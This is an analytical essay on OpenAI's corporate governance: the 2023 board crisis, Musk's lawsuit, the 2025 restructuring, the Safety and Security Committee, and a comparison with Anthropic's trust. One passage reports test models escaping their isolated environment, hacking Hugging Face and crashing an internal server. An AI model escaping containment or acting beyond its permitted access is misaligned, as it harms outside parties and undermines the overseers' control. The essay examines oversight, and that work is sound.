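The directors had the legal authority to fire Altman, but he was back in less than a week. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains this with an idea from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In their model, a public company gradually gives up its social commitments because a bidder can offer shareholders a higher price by promising to drop them. Each shareholder has too few votes to feel responsible for the result, so even those who prefer a clean company may sell to a dirty one. Boards that want to keep control then drop the commitments themselves.

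OpenAI had protected its board against this kind of pressure, but the chapter argues that it had guarded against the wrong people. Employees and Microsoft supplied things OpenAI could not do without, and it had also given them stakes in its profits. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". An employee on a plain salary has reason to prefer a stable employer, but one with equity gains a great deal if a risky strategy pays off. Between 2023 and early 2024, OpenAI's value, as implied by the price at which employees could sell their shares, rose from $29 billion to $80 billion. After the firing, outside investors were withdrawing from such sales and considering writing their stakes down to zero. Microsoft provided the computing power, and Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would come to a virtual standstill without Microsoft's servers.

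On this account, the directors had to give in or risk destroying the enterprise, including its social mission. The chapter presents its view of what happened inside OpenAI as speculation, and suggests that the board may have misjudged how strong the opposition was because the directors were so far removed from daily operations. It still concludes that drift towards profit may be inevitable for companies of this kind.

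Foley & Lardner's lawyers put more of the blame on how the board acted. The directors published a short statement on a slow news day before a holiday week and had no clear plan for explaining themselves, so Altman and his allies took control of the story. Nobody on the board represented investors or had deep governance experience. The Sudan charity's directors, by contrast, had spent years preparing for the bishop's departure. They surveyed donors on whether they would keep giving without him and tested whether fundraising letters drew fewer responses without his signature.

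Better preparation could have helped OpenAI's board. If it had told staff in November 2023 what Toner later said under oath about secrecy and resistance to oversight, some might not have signed the letter. It could also have waited until employees had completed the pending share sale, which valued the company at $86 billion. But neither step would have removed Microsoft's offer of jobs at the same pay, or the staff's interest in the value of their remaining shares. Foley & Lardner's lawyers concede that a charismatic leader or a well-timed event can override even carefully planned controls. The drift account therefore explains more of the outcome, though one episode is not enough to conclude that every such board would lose.

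Bainbridge holds that a company is a web of contracts, so even under his theory a board can command the company's property but cannot make people stay. Researchers who leave take their skills with them, unlike shareholders, who leave the company's assets in place when they sell. OpenAI's directors may also have decided that bringing Altman back was now better for the mission than losing the company. Leff raises the possibility that they simply changed their minds about what was best, and the business judgment rule would protect that decision just as it would protect the dismissal.

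Fried and Reiter argue that directors this independent may do too much for their mission as well as too little. They compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Its independent directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission, and in 2021 they announced that they would end sales by its Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed, and in 2022 it let the licensee keep selling permanently. Fried and Reiter argue that the firing at OpenAI nearly wiped out investors, and that some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start potential competitors.

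This comparison rests on only two companies, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. The harm also differed, because Altman's return averted the loss that OpenAI's investors faced. Still, their argument exposes a weakness in the case for better preparation, because even if a well-prepared board might have made the dismissal last, that would not show that it served the mission.

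The later board seems less likely to try to fire Altman. Olson (2026) writes in an opinion column, *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, that the nonprofit board still controls OpenAI but that its new members are pressing harder for investor returns. She sees little chance of another dramatic dismissal. If she is right, the directors themselves have drifted toward serving investors, and their legal independence from investors cannot prevent that.

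## Who can hold OpenAI to its mission: Musk's lawsuit and the 2025 restructuring

Few people outside a charity's board have standing (the legal right to bring a particular claim) to stop directors who drift from its purpose. The Dodge brothers could sue Ford because they owned shares, but a charity has no shareholders, and the public it serves generally cannot sue. Enforcement therefore falls mainly to state attorneys general. OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where its nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates. Fried and Reiter cite corporate law scholar Roberto Tallarita's warning that these offices are too busy and understaffed to police charities well.

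### When a donor can sue

Until 1964, only California's attorney general could sue to enforce a charitable trust, an arrangement in which someone holds money or property for a charitable purpose. That year, the state's Supreme Court ruled in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* that people with a "sufficient special interest", such as a charity's own trustees, could also sue. The court did not extend this right to the general public, because it wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits.

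A California appeals court applied the rule to a donor in 2005. The donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, on the condition that the money would go to another medical school if UCLA did not meet the terms of the gift. UCLA took the money but failed to hire a qualified person, and the court let the donor sue. The condition mattered because a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research, can.

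### *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued in 2024, dropped the case that June, and filed a similar one in federal court in August. He claimed he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly, and he accused Altman and Brockman of breaking both promises. His lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations came with no conditions.

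Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied OpenAI's request for summary judgment after a hearing in January 2026. In her order (*Musk v. Altman*, on FindLaw), she relied on the two California cases to hold that a donor who creates a charitable trust can enforce it. OpenAI also argued that Musk had lost any right to sue by giving through intermediaries, mostly donor-advised funds. Donors to these funds take an immediate tax deduction, give up ownership of the money, and then recommend which charities should receive it. The judge replied that OpenAI's rule would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

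She left the question of whether Musk had attached conditions for trial, and he had some evidence that he had. In September 2017 he wrote to the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. That November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose).

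Musk's greater difficulty was the statute of limitations. California allows three years to sue for fraud, counted from when the victim discovered it or should have, so his claim was too late if that happened before August 2021. He had testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". Altman sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

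Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he learned the full extent only in 2023. Altman had told him that investors should "never expect a profit", although OpenAI had set the cap on their profits above $250 billion. The judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk about that figure or about the transfer of nearly all the nonprofit's assets to the business.

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The jurors answered questions only about the time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), so nobody has decided whether OpenAI held Musk's money in trust or betrayed its charitable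 purpose. Musk had asked for hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, saying the result would set "a precedent to loot charities", as the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports.

The verdict is easy to defend, given what Musk wrote in 2020. But time limits on lawsuits suit a single theft better than a charity's gradual departure from its mission. A donor has little to complain about after the first small step, and may be too late to sue once the whole change is visible. The ruling on donors' standing helps future critics somewhat, though it is one trial judge's reading of California law, and most donors do not attach conditions to their gifts.

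### The October 2025 restructuring

The attorneys general won more from OpenAI than Musk did, without a trial. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), with the nonprofit as a large shareholder without control. Fried and Reiter link the plan to the Japanese investor SoftBank, which had made new funding conditional on removing the profit cap. OpenAI needed the attorneys general's approval, and after talks with them it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

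Delaware's attorney general then issued a "Statement of No Objection" after a review of more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that he had won concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, and so would not oppose the plan in court. OpenAI agreed to the terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October, and completed the restructuring the next day.

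The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. At the restructuring, the foundation held 26% of the PBC, Microsoft 27%, and other investors, employees and former employees 47%. The foundation also has a warrant, a right to more shares if the PBC reaches a certain value. In exchange, it gave up its claim to all profits above the cap.

A special class of shares gives the foundation far more power over the PBC than its 26% stake alone would. It appoints every director and can remove any of them. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can also remove up to a third of the board in a year, but the foundation could immediately choose the replacements. The foundation can also block changes to the PBC's mission, as well as certain mergers and asset sales.

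OpenAI's certificate of incorporation exempts safety and security issues from the balancing that Delaware law normally requires of a PBC's directors. On these issues, directors "must solely consider the Mission," not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model meets the company's own release thresholds. When OpenAI created the committee, Altman was a member (OpenAI, 2024). Its chair must now be a foundation director who does not sit on the PBC's board.

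Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. An earlier Not For Private Gain letter explains part of the objection, which is that directors of a PBC, unlike the nonprofit's directors, would not owe their primary duty to the mission. The safety exception only partly meets this objection, because it does not cover decisions on matters such as prices or who gets access to a product.

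### A delayed launch under three sets of rules

Suppose tests show that a new model could help criminals break into hospital computers. The board postpones the launch for three months, which costs the company $1 billion in profit.

Directors of an ordinary corporation would have to ask whether the delay was good for shareholders in the long run. If launching at once carried a 5% chance of lawsuits and lost customers costing $30 billion, the expected loss would be $1.5 billion, and waiting would be better for shareholders. At a 1% chance, the expected loss would be $300 million, and launching would be better. Harm to the hospitals would count only to the extent that it eventually cost the company money. A shareholder could sue over the delay on the company's behalf, but would probably lose under the business judgment rule unless the directors openly said they had another aim, as Henry Ford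 more or less did.

Before the restructuring, OpenAI's directors would have asked which choice served the mission, and the $1 billion would have mattered only as funding for later work. Investors had accepted those terms. An attorney general could have sued, and under the California cases, an outvoted director or a donor with a conditional gift perhaps could have too. All of them would have had more reason to challenge a hasty launch than a delayed one.

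In the PBC, directors may not count the lost $1 billion against a delay that concerns safety or security, as this one does. The certificate states that they do not breach their duty by following that rule. If they delayed for another reason, such as giving schools time to prepare for the product, they would have to balance profit, the mission and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware law does not set the weights, and Fried and Reiter point out that directors could give profit a weight of 33%, or 20%. Their decision stands if they are informed and have no conflict of interest, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it.

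Few shareholders could bring that challenge. While the PBC is unlisted, only holders of at least 2% of its shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. The foundation's 26% is worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), so a 2% stake would be worth roughly $15 billion. A stock market listing, which OpenAI is reportedly planning, would lower the threshold to 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, under section 367 of the Delaware Code. But the certificate protects directors who have no conflict of interest from paying damages, so a shareholder would have little to gain by suing.

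Enforcement is weaker if the board launches the dangerous model to earn the $1 billion. The hospitals could not sue the directors for neglecting the mission, because under the PBC statute directors owe no duty to the people the mission is supposed to benefit. A large shareholder who cared about the mission could try. Otherwise, the foundation would have to use its veto or replace the directors, and if it did nothing, only the attorneys general could realistically press it to act.

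### What the foundation owes other investors

A shareholder that can choose the board may owe fiduciary duties of its own. Fried and Reiter note that in Delaware these duties can apply even when a controlling shareholder only blocks a decision. Courts worry that the controlling shareholder will use its power to benefit itself at the other shareholders' expense, for example by making the company buy its products at inflated prices. Under the strictest form of review, it must prove that such a deal was entirely fair.

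In his 2025 article "A Course Correction for Controlling Shareholder Transactions", Bainbridge argues that Delaware's courts had come to treat too many shareholders as controllers and to review too many of their dealings strictly. The article is about business corporations in general, so applying it to the foundation is an inference. If the foundation's committee blocked the launch in the example, the foundation would bear $260 million of the lost $1 billion through its 26% stake, and the other shareholders would bear $740 million. The foundation would gain no money that the other shareholders did not, so under Bainbridge's approach a court would probably have little reason to intervene.

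The restructuring terms also require the PBC to give the foundation staff and resources free of charge. If that cost $100 million in a year, other shareholders would in effect pay $74 million for something only the foundation received. This looks more like the self-dealing that worries courts. Under Bainbridge's view of the company as a web of contracts, the foundation could respond that the terms were public and investors accepted shares under them. That defence would be weaker for new demands.

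Bainbridge might object more to the veto itself. He argues that judges should stay out of business decisions because whoever can overturn a board holds the real authority. The same argument would apply to the Safety and Security Committee, because on safety it has the final say and the PBC's board can only make proposals. Director primacy would favour leaving the decision with the PBC's own board, though the two boards share so many members that the distinction may not matter much in practice.

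### How the safeguards have worked

The best evidence for the new arrangement comes from Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, who testified at Musk's trial in May 2026. He said the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. This shows the veto is more than a formality. But he gave few details about when and why the committee intervened, so it is hard to tell whether the delays hurt OpenAI much, or whether they came before or after the restructuring.

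A more serious case arose that summer. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. Not For Private Gain treats the incident as a possible breach of the rule that safety decisions must be based only on the mission. That may be too strong, since staff can misjudge a danger without putting profit first. But the committee oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so it should have heard about such warnings.

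The committee may not have the means to find out for itself. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the PBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

Until September 2026, Kolter was also the only foundation director who did not sit on the PBC's board. The others had to supervise themselves: a director might approve a launch for the PBC partly because it would please investors, then have to judge for the foundation whether the PBC had served humanity. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

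The attorneys general had foreseen part of this problem and required the OpenAI Foundation to have, by late October 2026, a second director who served only on its board. That September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. His appointment gives the committee another expert who owes no duty to the PBC's shareholders. The overlap among the other directors remains, and Christiano also advises a US government centre that evaluates AI models, where he must stay out of all matters involving OpenAI.

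### Anthropic's trust and the limits of structure

Christiano was also one of the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exercises a different kind of outside control over Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival and another PBC. The trust has up to five trustees, who serve one-year terms, choose their successors and have no financial stake in the company. As Fried and Reiter described it in May 2026, the trust had appointed four of Anthropic's seven directors, and no trustee sat on the board. This separation avoids OpenAI's problem of directors supervising themselves.

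In other respects the trust is weaker than the foundation. Some board decisions may require the vote of a particular director chosen by investors, or the votes of 61% of the directors, while the trust's four appointees make up only 57%. The trust also has no committee that can halt a model's release, and Anthropic's directors may always weigh profit, even in decisions about safety. Most importantly, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has not disclosed the required majority, though its advisers say it grows over time.

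Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" and think it explains why investors accept the trust. They argue that OpenAI's restructuring left the main danger of 2023 in place, because directors whom investors cannot remove may still harm the business without helping the mission. They contrast OpenAI with Hershey, the chocolate maker, whose controlling trust needs the company's profits to support a school and so has much the same interests as other shareholders. They do not expect another dramatic clash at OpenAI soon. OpenAI presumably chose the new directors partly because it expected them to behave differently from their predecessors, and engineers could take an abandoned project to a competitor.

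Fried and Reiter's argument shows why investors would prefer Anthropic's arrangement, but it is less persuasive as advice to the public, because a kill switch protects investors from conscientious trustees as well as reckless ones. They reply that shareholders would be unlikely to use it when humanity was really at risk, partly for fear of public criticism, but this assumes shareholders would recognise the risk in time. They argue more convincingly that if one company holds back a profitable but dangerous product, companies without such guardians may sell it instead, which limits what a safeguard at one or two companies can achieve.

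Andrew Goldblatt of UCLA worries more about pressure to favor profit over the mission. In the abstract of *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, posted on LexBlog, he argues that OpenAI uses the PBC form backwards. Delaware designed it for businesses that add a public purpose, such as a clothing company that wants to pay its suppliers more than it has to. The law protects the directors of such a company when they give up some profit. Because OpenAI started with a mission and added profit, the same law protects its directors when they give up some of the mission. They are also protected from damages, and a mission as broad as OpenAI's provides no clear standard for judging how well they have balanced it against profit.

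This criticism is strong for everyday commercial decisions. On safety, OpenAI's certificate is stricter than the statute, so the strength of the criticism depends on how many decisions count as safety issues. Fried and Reiter think that many AI projects are likely to raise such issues, in which case the mission-only rule would apply widely. But OpenAI has not published its interpretation, and a narrow one would leave most decisions to the balancing test.

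Goldblatt also doubts that any structure can withstand steady commercial pressure or government demands. He compares how Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the US Department of Defense in February 2026. Anthropic resisted the department's demands at great commercial risk, while OpenAI, which has more elaborate safeguards, did not visibly resist. He credits the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leader. One episode is not enough to tell whether leadership or some other difference between the companies explains their responses, and a safeguard that depends on one leader's conviction can disappear when that person leaves or changes their mind. Goldblatt still thinks structure is useful because it can make failures visible and give them consequences, which gives outsiders a chance to respond. So far, OpenAI's structure has not provided much of that visibility by itself. The public learned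 of the committee's two formal delays because Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit.
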